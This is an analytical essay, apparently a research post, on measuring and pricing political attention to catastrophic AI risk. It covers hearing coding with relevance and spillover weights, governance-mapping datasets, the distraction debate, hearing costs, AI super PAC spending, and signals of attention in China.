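The same hearing can therefore have a relevance share anywhere from 18% to 62%. I would count subjects rather than members, because a member who asks one question about losing control and three about chips hasn't spent all her time on catastrophe. Counting words would be better still. Tokuda asked two other questions first and left no time for an answer on superintelligence, so that subject took up much less than 1/28 of the discussion.

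Most of the questions were neutral, but Krishnamoorthi announced a bill that would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values. When a witness from Anthropic explained that safety testing might reduce the dangers, Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". He showed concern but didn't propose a measure.

### What laws and official reports cover

Coding one hearing by hand takes an afternoon, and coding every AI law that way would take much longer. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA. The project is a collaboration between the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, the Georgetown centre that houses the Emerging Technology Observatory. According to CSET, the team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on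 six documents.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April that covers over 1,000 documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses AGORA as it stood on March 23, 2026. It rates each document against a list of 24 risks, which include bias, job quality and weapons. These are the risks that the most and fewest documents cover, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative:

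| Most covered | Least covered |
| --- | --- |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | The welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI agents interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Centralisation of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Two of the 24 risks are especially relevant to catastrophe: AI with dangerous capabilities, and AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Neither is in the table, so both rank somewhere in the middle 14. This ranking can't provide a relevance share because the project's charts count documents with good coverage of a risk, and a single document can cover ten risks well.

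The project also warns that its model tends to find coverage wherever a document uses general governance language, which probably explains why "governance failure" ranks so high. An earlier version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, said that the model did not understand the category well enough for that result to be usable. A systematic check of the method was still under way when the update appeared. Most of the documents come from the United States, and most of those from the federal government, so the team asks readers not to treat the results as globally representative.

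Choosing different documents can give a very different impression. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, scores 21 policy documents and gives alignment and control one of its higher averages, 1.04. But it also finds that in nearly nine in ten pairings of a policy with a risk, the policy either doesn't mention the risk or mentions it without requiring anything. A handful of well-known AI policies will usually give more attention to loss of control than a set of a thousand documents that includes rules for military drones.

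The Emerging Technology Observatory examined the same 147 laws enacted by Congress that it had counted in AGORA. Fewer of these laws mention a risk or harm from AI than propose government support, meetings of interested groups or new institutions. About twice as many address risks, such as unreliability, as address harms, such as injury.

Safety is the third most common type of risk in those enactments, after security and reliability, but that ranking doesn't show how many of them are about catastrophe. The safety label covers a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI, but also less relevant work, such as making sure that military systems can operate without GPS. Researchers can use such labels to find candidate enactments, but then have to read the text of each one.

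State governments have paid even less attention to losing control of AI. Migineishvili and colleagues compared 18 reports by state AI committees, mostly from 2023 to 2025, with research papers on AI risk. Both comparisons use the same list of 24 risks as the MIT project.

| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
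| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. With only 18 reports that is impossible, and 16% fits three of them.)

These figures count any mention, however brief, so the relevance share of the average report must have been very low. The comparison exaggerates how unusual the committees were, because the research papers were written to list AI risks. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a reason for the committee's work. The reports covered even ordinary risks less thoroughly than benefits. In agriculture, for example, they described benefits but no risks.

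*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts six bills in Congress between March 15, 2025 and March 15, 2026 that explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on work, including the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act and the AI Workforce Training Act. The bills focus mainly on collecting better data on those effects and supporting training.

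All six bills have a relevance share of zero. But data on how fast AI replaces workers would also show how capable AI is becoming, which a safety regulator would want to know. With a spillover of 0.1, the six bills count as 0.6 of a bill on catastrophic risk, and with a spillover of 0.3 they count as 1.8. GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably tell which layoffs AI caused, which is a reason to prefer the lower spillover.

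### Whether one worry distracts from another

People who work on AI disagree about whether spillover exists. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment in public debate, quotes the editorial's complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". On this view, officials have limited time for AI, so time spent on extinction leaves less for biased algorithms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that one worry about AI tends to strengthen the others.

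The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants were asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they were asked how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they were asked all three questions.

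The existential headlines had these effects, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | Experiment | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.28 |
| The same | 3 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 |
| The same | 3 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42, borderline after correction |
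| The same | 3 | +0.11, not significant |

The correction accounts for the number of effects the researchers tested, since some will look real by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points suggests distraction, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Participants worried more about immediate harms than existential ones throughout. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems a fair conclusion.

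But the experiments are weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee that adds a hearing on extinction has to drop something else, while a participant can rate every danger ten out of ten. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the findings count against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

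Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, test the distraction argument as philosophers would, by writing out its premises. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies turn public discussion towards the future.
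4. It leads politicians to focus on laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

A further premise is that these effects, if they are real, distract people from harms that AI causes today.

The paper questions both steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom than talk of extinction, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, dominated policy debates without any such talk. Politicians haven't ignored present harms either. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill aimed at preventing catastrophe. Even where the effects occur, attention to one danger of AI need not reduce attention to another, because legislators might instead spend less time on an unrelated issue such as farming.

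Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data first, which might do little to prevent extinction. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has an interest in the answer. But readers can check the paper's reasoning without trusting him, and some other evidence is consistent with it. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $1.3 million in August 2023, just after warnings of extinction had become front-page news. The foundation's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was less than half as large.

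At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, by contrast, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophe and one concerned democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better places to address present harms, but those subjects still got less of the leaders' time.

Most of this debate is about whether talk of extinction harms work on bias or jobs. Spillover depends on whether attention to bias or jobs affects work on extinction risk, and there is much less evidence on that. In their main text, Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of the existential headlines, so these results don't show whether reading about bias makes people more or less worried about extinction.

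I think attention to other issues probably takes time from catastrophic risk within a single hearing but helps committees address it over several years. Tokuda's question on superintelligence went unanswered because she had used her time on other subjects. When Seth Moulton asked what an international agreement on AI should include, the witness began with missiles and autonomous weapons and ran out of time as he reached superintelligence. Over several years, though, a committee that has learned how to question AI companies about privacy can use that experience when it turns to dangerous capabilities.

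### Borderline cases

The hardest items to code are those that could concern catastrophe or something much more ordinary, depending on why people raised them.

Cyberattacks by AI agents are the most important of these. In coverage of the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, discussion of whether people can keep control of such agents is relevant, but discussion of who pays for the damage isn't. The choice of label also matters, because a coder using the MIT list might file the breach under security weaknesses, one of the most covered risks, or under interacting AI agents, one of the least covered. Fraud by criminals who use AI has a relevance share of zero in either case.

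The words "audit" and "incident report" are weak evidence that a rule is a safety measure. For example, one rule that AGORA classes as an impact assessment has the Coast Guard assess uncrewed vessels for possible use in its missions. A yearly audit of hiring software for bias is at least a check on AI, though the people who carry it out may know nothing about testing whether a model can design viruses. A rule that requires leading developers to report dangerous incidents is mostly relevant, and it gives officials powers that they could later extend.

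How to count attention to export controls on AI chips depends on the speaker's purpose. A speaker may want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, gain time for safety work, or just help American companies win. One witness at the House hearing wanted tighter controls and also suggested limited talks with China about shared risks and how to verify commitments. Coders should treat a speech on chip smuggling as neutral unless it gives a purpose. The controls have some spillover into safety, because officials who can trace advanced chips could use the same records to enforce a safety agreement.

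Limits on data centres slow AI development only if companies can't build elsewhere. Since most opponents of data centres worry about noise, electricity and the local environment, a town council that rejects one should usually count as neutral with low spillover. But a national cap on computing power meant to slow the development of dangerous systems would be highly relevant.

Lawmakers can treat competition with China as a reason to oppose safety rules. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by an analyst who had testified at three recent hearings and opposes broad regulation of AI, calls this competition the dominant concern in Congress at the time. He contrasts two Senate hearings. In May 2023, senators and witnesses at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing discussed licences and audits for AI. In May 2025, the Commerce Committee held "Winning the AI Race", announced as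 a hearing to find ways to remove restraints on the industry.

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at both hearings. In 2023 he urged senators to regulate AI, and in 2025 he said that requiring government approval before companies released new AI would be "disastrous". Counting hearings or witnesses would give the two appearances equal weight, although he argued in opposite directions.

People who talk about competing with China sometimes argue for safety too. At the House hearing, Anthropic's Jack Clark told members that America could win the race but that winning wouldn't be enough without safety. Another witness warned that if either country built superintelligence, everyone could lose. Coders therefore shouldn't treat the word "race" alone as a sign of opposition to safety. Attitudes have also changed since 2025, so coders need to assess each year separately.

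The next table applies the formula to typical examples. Its values are starting points for a coder to argue with.

| Item | Relevance share | Spillover | Weight per hour | Usual direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control over AI agents after a cyberattack | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 | Supports |
| Incident reports from leading developers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.88 | Supports |
| Export controls on chips | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | Neutral |
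| Bias audits of hiring software | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Supports |
| Local limits on data centres | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Neutral |
| Racing China without safety rules | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Opposes |

Spillover hardly affects the top two items, because most of their content is already relevant, but the weight of the bottom three depends entirely on it.

### Low, middle and high spillover

Because most attention to AI is about other things, the choice of spillover can matter more than all the careful coding of relevance. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours on AI in a year, divided like this:

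- 10 hours on catastrophic risk, all in favour of action
- 40 hours on jobs, bias and privacy, in favour of rules
- 20 hours on the government's own use of AI, neutral
- 30 hours on competitiveness, against rules

If the same spillover, s, also applies to everything except the first ten hours, the supporting total is 10 + 40s and the opposing total is 30s. In a second legislature, jobs, bias and privacy get 20 hours and competitiveness gets 50. Both legislatures have a relevance share of 10%.

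| Spillover | First legislature: supporting, opposing, net hours | Second legislature: supporting, opposing, net hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low, 0.05 | 12, 1.5, 10.5 | 11, 2.5, 8.5 |
| Middle, 0.2 | 18, 6, 12 | 14, 10, 4 |
| High, 0.5 | 30, 15, 15 | 20, 25, −5 |

The two legislatures look much alike at low spillover. At high spillover, the first has 15 net hours in favour of safety measures and the second has 5 net hours against. The second legislature's total turns negative once spillover passes one third. Coding whether attention favours or opposes safety measures is therefore especially important for people who believe that all attention to AI helps, since arguments against rules will spill over too.

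Only supporting hours belong in the substitutes formula, because a hearing that opposes safety rules doesn't replace any of a donor's work. It makes that work harder, so it should lower the estimate of tractability. In the earlier example of a field with $100 million in funding, undiscounted attention worth $300 million cut the value of an extra dollar by three quarters. With the first legislature's mix, the dollar keeps 74% of its value at low spillover, 65% at middle and 53% at high.

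All three are more than double the undiscounted figure, so discounting is worth doing even if people disagree about the spillover. I would use 0.2 where the records are too thin to code each subject separately, and report the results for 0.05 and 0.5 beside it. Someone who thinks other issues crowd out catastrophic risk could also try a negative value for the hours on jobs, bias and privacy. At −0.1, those 40 hours would cancel four of the first legislature's ten hours on catastrophic risk.

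Researchers could narrow this range by studying committees that had never discussed catastrophic AI risk and checking whether those that held hearings on jobs or bias took it up sooner than the others. A committee whose chair is interested in AI might take up both subjects anyway, so the comparison should account for the chair's earlier speeches and bills.

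## Converting attention into dollars or researcher-years

Adding hearings to grants requires a value for k, the exchange rate in the substitutes formula. Nobody sells hearings, so a researcher has to estimate the price in one of three ways:

- **Production cost** is what the time of members, staff and witnesses costs. Using it assumes that an hour on a government salary does about as much as an hour that a grant pays for.
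- **Advocate's price** is what someone who wants the hearing would pay to get it. This assumes that buyers know what they are getting.
- **Policy value** is the change the hearing makes in the chance of a policy, multiplied by what the policy is worth. This assumes that someone can estimate both numbers.

For the same two-hour hearing, these prices can differ by a factor of more than 40.

### What a two-hour hearing costs

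One example is a House Science Committee hearing with four witnesses, the average number for AI hearings. *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025), a Congressional Research Service brief, lists a salary of $174,000 a year for most members of Congress. *House Committee Funding* (2025), also from the Congressional Research Service, gives the committee's budget for 2025 and 2026 as $15.232 million, or about $7.6 million a year.

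The other inputs in the table are assumptions, including a 2,000-hour working year, 20 members who each spend an hour preparing, and a committee that holds 40 hearings a year and spends half its budget on them.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 members, 3 hours each | $87 an hour | $5,220 |
| 20 aides, 5 hours each | $50 an hour | $5,000 |
| Committee staff and expenses | $7.616 million × ½ ÷ 40 | $95,200 |
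| 4 witnesses, 20 hours each | $150 an hour | $12,000 |
| Total | | $117,420 |

If we also assume that a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the hearing is worth about 0.6 researcher-years.

Committee staff and expenses make up four fifths of the total, so the assumed number of hearings affects it most. With 80 hearings a year the total falls to about $70,000, and with 20 it rises to about $213,000. Using Energy and Commerce's budget of $28.8 million for the two years would raise the total to about $202,000 under the same assumptions. These figures are slightly low because committee budgets leave out pension and insurance contributions for staff.

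Members' salaries are a small item because they exclude the cost of running members' offices. The average House member gets an allowance of $1,928,107 for staff, travel, rent and other expenses. Adding it to the salary raises the cost of a member's hour from $87 to about $1,050. At that rate, and without the separate line for aides, the hearing costs about $170,000. But much of the allowance pays for work unrelated to hearings, such as helping constituents.

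A top-down calculation gives a much larger number. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) puts funding for House and Senate operations at $3.5 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. If Congress holds 1,600 hearings a year, that is $2.2 million per hearing. *Legislative Branch Appropriations* (Brudnick, 2026) puts the whole legislative branch act at $7.125 billion. Using that total, which includes bodies that support Congress, would double the cost per hearing. Both figures treat hearings as the only thing Congress produces, so they are far too high for a single hearing but useful as upper bounds.

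The bottom-up figure of $117,000 per hearing seems closer to the truth. At that rate, the $300 million of attention in the earlier examples would take about 2,600 hearings, more than Congress held on all subjects in an average year between 1971 and 2010.

### The British price of a written question

The UK government publishes an average cost for answering a written parliamentary question. Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee in June that the 2012 figure was £164, or about £230 after inflation (*Written Parliamentary Questions*, 2026, transcript). He suspects that £230 is too low.

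He has good reason to. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Leader of the House of Commons* (2026), which summarizes his follow-up letter in July, explains that the 2012 figure came from a 1991 costing exercise. The figure also leaves out Parliament's own costs. The government has promised a new study. Anyone using £230 should check it against a later letter on the same subject, the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Letter from the Leader of the House of Commons* (2026), dated August 26.

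The ten written answers in the earlier Hansard example cost £230 each, or £2,300 in total. Answering questions cost ministers about £18.5 million in 2025, which implies they answered roughly 80,000. Assuming a British researcher costs £80,000 a year, answering about 350 questions costs as much as one researcher-year.

The average cost of answering a question differs between governments. The Welsh government put its own average at £112 for 2022 to 2024, according to a research paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly, which found little other evidence. Such averages may leave out the most expensive questions, because departments can refuse questions that would cost too much to answer. The UK government's threshold is £850, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records.

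The larger problem is that an average cost is the same whatever the question was about. Campbell's example of a poor use of money was a question about which budget had paid for the cat flap at 10 Downing Street. If every question is valued at the average of £230, that one counts as much as a question about whether the government could shut down a dangerous AI system.

Other official prices cover only part of the work. Parallel Parliament's *Times of Sittings* (2026) gives the average cost of a Friday sitting in the House of Lords as £84,248 in allowances for 267 members, or about £316 per member. This excludes catering and the staff who prepare the business. British laws have no official price, because the government holds no data on what it costs to produce and pass a bill (Parallel Parliament, *Legislative Process*, 2026).

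### What advocates pay

An advocate who wants a hearing can pay lobbyists to ask for one. Because the campaign may fail, the price depends on how much it raises the chance of success:

advocate's price = cost of the campaign ÷ increase in the chance of the hearing

Suppose two lobbyists work for six months at a cost of $200,000 and raise the chance of a hearing from 20% to 60%. The cost per additional expected hearing is $200,000 ÷ 0.4, or $500,000.

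Lobbying disclosures give only a rough estimate of the cost. Organisations that lobby the US federal government must file quarterly reports that list the issues and bills they worked on but give a single spending total. A company that reports $1 million and lists AI, tax, trade and immigration might have spent $900,000 on AI or $50,000. Dividing the total evenly would assign $250,000 to AI, but that is a guess. The reports also don't name the officials whom lobbyists met, so they can't show how much of officials' time the money bought.

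Campaign spending is easier to trace. Most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give the money to candidates. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), these groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, or about $1.2 million per seat. The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

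Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Stan's figures for the same race total about $23 million, with Leading the Future spending $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the money against Bores kept out one supporter of regulation without clearly electing an opponent of it.

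Money raised is a worse guide to political attention than money spent. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million and Public First Action raised $80 million, together more than two and a half times the $79 million total. Some of the difference was never available for elections. Anthropic, for example, gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not use the money to influence elections. The $79 million also leaves out state contests, on which Meta had announced plans to spend $65 million, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

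We can estimate a price for the hearing from campaign spending if we assume that each $1.2 million was meant to influence one member for a two-year term of 4,000 working hours, and that the donors hoped the member would spend 2% of that time, or 80 hours, on AI. On these assumptions, the donors paid about $14,500 per hour. The 20 members at the hearing spend 60 hours on it in total, so the price is about $870,000.

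This figure is weak, partly because the 2% is invented. Donors also mainly wanted votes, and a member who never attends a hearing on AI can still vote the way the donors hoped. Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant not mentioning AI, so voters who saw them may have paid no more attention to AI than before.

Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races, by Sledge's count in late October. Money spent on a safe seat can't do much to change who wins, so some of it probably bought goodwill from people who were going to be in Congress anyway. That spending would be closer to payment for access, though nobody outside these groups can say how much access it bought.

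Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, which few charities could match. If an AI company would pay $5 million to prevent a hearing and a safety group could afford only $200,000 to get one, the difference mostly reflects how much money each has.

Political spenders can also misjudge what their money will buy. Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

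### What the hearing could change

Policy value depends on what happens after the hearing:

policy value = change in the chance of the policy × value of the policy

In the earlier model, an incident reporting law had a 16% chance of passing. Suppose a hearing raises that to 17%, and that funders would together pay $500 million to have the law. The hearing is then worth $5 million, or 25 researcher-years. If it raises the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $500,000. A hearing that persuades members to block the law and lowers its chance by one percentage point is worth minus $5 million, even though holding it takes the same resources.

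This price comes closest of the three to what a donor cares about, but its inputs are the hardest to find. To estimate the effect of a hearing, a researcher could compare bills that received hearings with similar bills that didn't. But committee chairs tend to give hearings to bills they already want to advance, so the comparison would probably exaggerate the effect. The value of the law is just as uncertain. Someone who accepts Thorstad's criticism of the argument for existential risk might put it at $50 million rather than $500 million.

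### Choosing between the prices

| Method | Price of the same hearing | Researcher-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production cost | $117,000 | 0.6 |
| Production cost, with members' offices | $170,000 | 0.9 |
| Advocate's price, from lobbying | $500,000 | 2.5 |
| Advocate's price, from campaign spending | $870,000 | 4.4 |
| Policy value, if the hearing helps | $5 million | 25 |
| Policy value, if it does harm | −$5 million | −25 |

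An estimate of neglectedness should count political attention at its production cost, because it already counts money by the amount spent. A $1 million grant counts as $1 million whether the research it funds changes a law or goes unread. Counting hearings by their policy value would mean comparing the results of one resource with the cost of another.

The mistake would have a large effect. In a field with $100 million in funding, counting ten such hearings at production cost would leave an extra dollar with 99% of the value it would have without them under the substitutes formula, while counting them at a policy value of $5 million each would reduce that to 67%.

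Production cost still has to be discounted for relevance. With the shares from the earlier ten-hour example, 28% of the hearing's cost counts, or about $33,000.

A donor planning a campaign can use the advocate's price to estimate how much money existing attention saves them. If a chair has already scheduled the hearing, the donor can save the $500,000 it would have cost to get one. Policy value helps the donor decide whether the campaign would be worthwhile at all.

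### Advertising rates and news coverage

Public relations firms have often priced news coverage by its advertising-value equivalent, which is what an advertisement of the same size would have cost. If a half-page advertisement costs $30,000, a half-page article is valued at $30,000. Some firms then multiply that figure because they assume readers trust news more than advertising.

The Barcelona Principles, which communications measurement bodies agreed on in 2010, state that advertising-value equivalents are not the value of public relations. They recommend measuring outcomes, such as changes in what people know or do.

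An advertising rate is the price of space and doesn't show whether anyone read the article or what they thought of it. An advertiser controls the message, but an article about a safety bill may quote three people who think the bill would ruin the industry and still have the same advertising value as if all three had praised it. The method also gives more weight to publications with wealthy readers, which charge more for advertising. A story in a financial newspaper could count for fifty times as much as one in a local paper that the committee chair's constituents read. The multipliers make the estimates worse because they have no agreed basis.

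If news coverage has to be converted into dollars, reporters' time is a better basis. A story that takes one reporter two days at $500 a day costs $1,000 to produce. To estimate the effect of the coverage, a researcher should look at polls or later hearings.

### The shadow price of agenda time

A shadow price is the value of having one more unit of something scarce. Suppose a committee has time for 40 hearings a year, and the best hearing it has to leave out would be worth $1.9 million to the public. The shadow price of a hearing slot is then $1.9 million, although holding the hearing costs only $117,000.

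In symbols, let v(h) be the value of spending h hours on an issue. A committee that wants to do the most good with a total of H hours should divide them so that the last hour on each issue adds the same amount:

v₁′(h₁) = v₂′(h₂) = … = λ, with h₁ + h₂ + … = H

Here λ is the shadow price. Real committees don't plan their year like this, but the formula shows what an AI hearing displaces. If the chair drops a hearing on weather satellites to make room for it, the loss is whatever the satellite hearing would have achieved.

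In an ordinary market, a shadow price above the production cost would lead people to produce more hearings until the two were equal. Congress can add hearings only to a limited extent. The House gave the Science Committee 8% more money than in the previous Congress, which can pay for more staff but can't give the chair more time. A House member may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, a limit that dates from 1975, plus up to four others such as part-time workers and interns. Members also may not accept private money for official activities, so a donor can't legally pay an office to spend more time on AI.

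Salaries don't reflect the scarcity either. Members of Congress have been paid $174,000 a year since 2009, so by salary an hour of their time costs the same $87 as it did then, however many more subjects now compete for it. That is slightly less than the $100 an hour for an AI policy researcher paid $200,000 a year.

In Britain, members who ask written questions use the government's attention for free, because the government pays the £230. Campbell describes an arms race in which members seem to treat the number of questions they ask as a sign of how good they are. As a Home Office minister, he insisted on seeing every answer before it went out. Hiring more officials to draft answers would not have given him more time to read them.

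Money can still help indirectly. A good briefing paper lets a legislator learn in ten minutes what might otherwise take an hour, and a campaign can persuade a committee chair to choose AI over another subject. But the campaign moves time from one issue to another, and the group whose issue lost the slot may start its own campaign.

### One resource counted three times

Suppose a foundation pays $200,000 for a lobbying campaign. The campaign leads to a hearing, and ten newspapers report on it. A careless estimate might add these amounts:

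- $200,000 for the grant
- $500,000 for the hearing, at the advocate's price
- $300,000 for the articles, at advertising rates

The $1 million total counts the campaign money twice, because the advocate's price is an estimate of what such campaigns cost. It also includes the price, at advertising rates, of space that nobody bought.

At production cost, the same events come to about $322,000: the $200,000 grant, $117,000 for the hearing and perhaps $5,000 for ten reporters who each spend a day on the story. These amounts don't overlap, because foundations, taxpayers and newspapers pay for different people's time. An estimate that leaves out news reports on hearings would drop the $5,000.

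Policy values need more care because they can overlap. If the hearing matters partly because newspapers will cover it, its $5 million value already includes the effect of the coverage. Most of the grant's value comes from the hearing it helped bring about. The total should include only one of the grant, the hearing and the coverage, preferably the last event in the chain whose effect the researcher can estimate.

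Campaign finance adds a simpler kind of double counting. Think Big, the group that spent over $8 million against Bores, got most of its money from Leading the Future, according to Scripps News. A total that included both Leading the Future's transfers and Think Big's spending would count the same dollars twice. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article, reports that Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. Such transfers are harder to trace. The safest rule is to count only final spending, such as payments for advertisements and mailings. A researcher should also check whether philanthropic totals already include grants to the same advocacy groups.

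Money spent against a candidate can draw attention to his cause, so opposing campaigns' budgets don't simply cancel out. In the Bores race, Public First outspent Leading the Future by about $7 million, but that difference doesn't measure how much attention voters gave to AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The researcher should therefore record each side's spending separately and use polls to measure its effect on voters.

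### When to refuse to convert

Some attention can't be sensibly priced. When Rand Paul blocked a bill on AI agents by refusing unanimous consent, he spent perhaps a minute, or about $1.45 of his salary. No grant could have done the same, and the effect on policy might be worth millions of dollars, positive or negative. Votes, vetoes and a Speaker's decisions about what reaches the floor belong in the estimate as events, with a note of who made them and what they changed.

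Public concern should also be reported in its own units, not converted into dollars or researcher-years. It costs a voter nothing to name AI as the country's main problem, and pollsters' fees measure only the cost of running the poll.

A conversion into money can gain more authority than it deserves, as happened in India. Mint's *Parliament cost to taxpayers* (2026) traces a popular claim that each minute of parliament costs 250,000 rupees. A discussion paper from the lower house put the cost at 29,000 rupees in 2008. A minister reportedly gave the higher figure in 2012, and people were still citing it in 2026. The think tank PRS found no explanation of how either figure was calculated, and called putting a rupee value on parliament's work "inherently problematic".

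Cost per hour can rise because a parliament is doing less. In its 2026 monsoon session, India's lower house sat for about 17.5 hours and lost about 79.5 to interruptions and adjournments. If its running costs didn't change, each hour it sat cost more than five times as much as it would have without them. A researcher who multiplied the hours sat by this higher hourly cost would find that the disruption hadn't reduced attention.

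Conversion works best for routine work that a donor could otherwise pay for, such as a committee's research or an official's written answers. It is also reasonable for a hearing that mostly gathers evidence. But if a different pricing method would change which policy appears more neglected, the estimate should report attention unconverted, next to the money. For the hearing above, it would list two hours, 20 members and four witnesses, with 28% of the time counting towards catastrophic risk.

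## Comparing democracies and one-party states

Stanford HAI counts the AI laws that each G20 country passed from 2016 to 2025. The United States has 25, South Korea 17, the United Kingdom 6 and China 1. Using these counts to compare political attention would wrongly imply that China's government had barely noticed AI.

Yet Chinese regulators issued labelling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025, and rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, have been in force since July 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that the newer rules ban virtual partners and family members for minors. Companies must obey both sets of rules, but the chart leaves them out because it counts only laws, and government agencies issued these as administrative measures.

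Digital Policy Alert, which supplies the data, tracks Chinese regulators, but in a separate category. For example, its entry *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* lists the framework under the executive branch.

Counting laws can also give credit for legislation that requires nothing new. For example, China's legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but the clause introduced no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

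### Signals that replace hearings, bills and polls

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, meets in full only once a year, and most decisions on AI happen elsewhere. Seven kinds of evidence can partly replace the records that researchers use in democracies:

| Signal | Nearest equivalent in a democracy | What it reveals | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politburo study session | Cabinet discussion | Top leaders set aside time for the subject | Any disagreement among them |
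| State Council legislative plan | Government's programme of bills | Which laws officials expect to draft | Why an item disappears |
| Ministry or agency rule | Regulation, and often a law | What companies must do | Disputes between ministries, and how often officials enforce it |
| Technical standard | Agency guidance | Which risks experts and regulators recognise | Whether companies follow it |
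| Leader's speech | President's or prime minister's speech | Aims that lower officials can safely pursue | What the leader means by a broad phrase |
| Party newspaper | None | The line that the leadership wants others to take | What readers think |
| Delegate's proposal | Member's bill or written question | Concerns outside the leadership | Whether anyone with power agrees |

The Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. It holds about eight sessions a year on all subjects, so the 2025 session was roughly 12% of that year's total. Probably no more than 2% or 3% of hearings in Congress were about AI. These shares don't show that Chinese leaders gave AI several times as much attention, because a study session takes a few hours and Congress holds hearings all year.

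Changes in legislative plans help track political attention. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. The omission suggested less interest in one comprehensive law, though agencies kept issuing narrower rules.

Officials often publish draft rules for comment. The Wilson Center's *Listening and Learning* argues that these comment periods give advocates a legitimate opening in a system that normally keeps them away from policymakers. Comparing the draft with the final text can also reveal private bargaining. The final rules on human-like services, for instance, dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, but strengthened protection for children.

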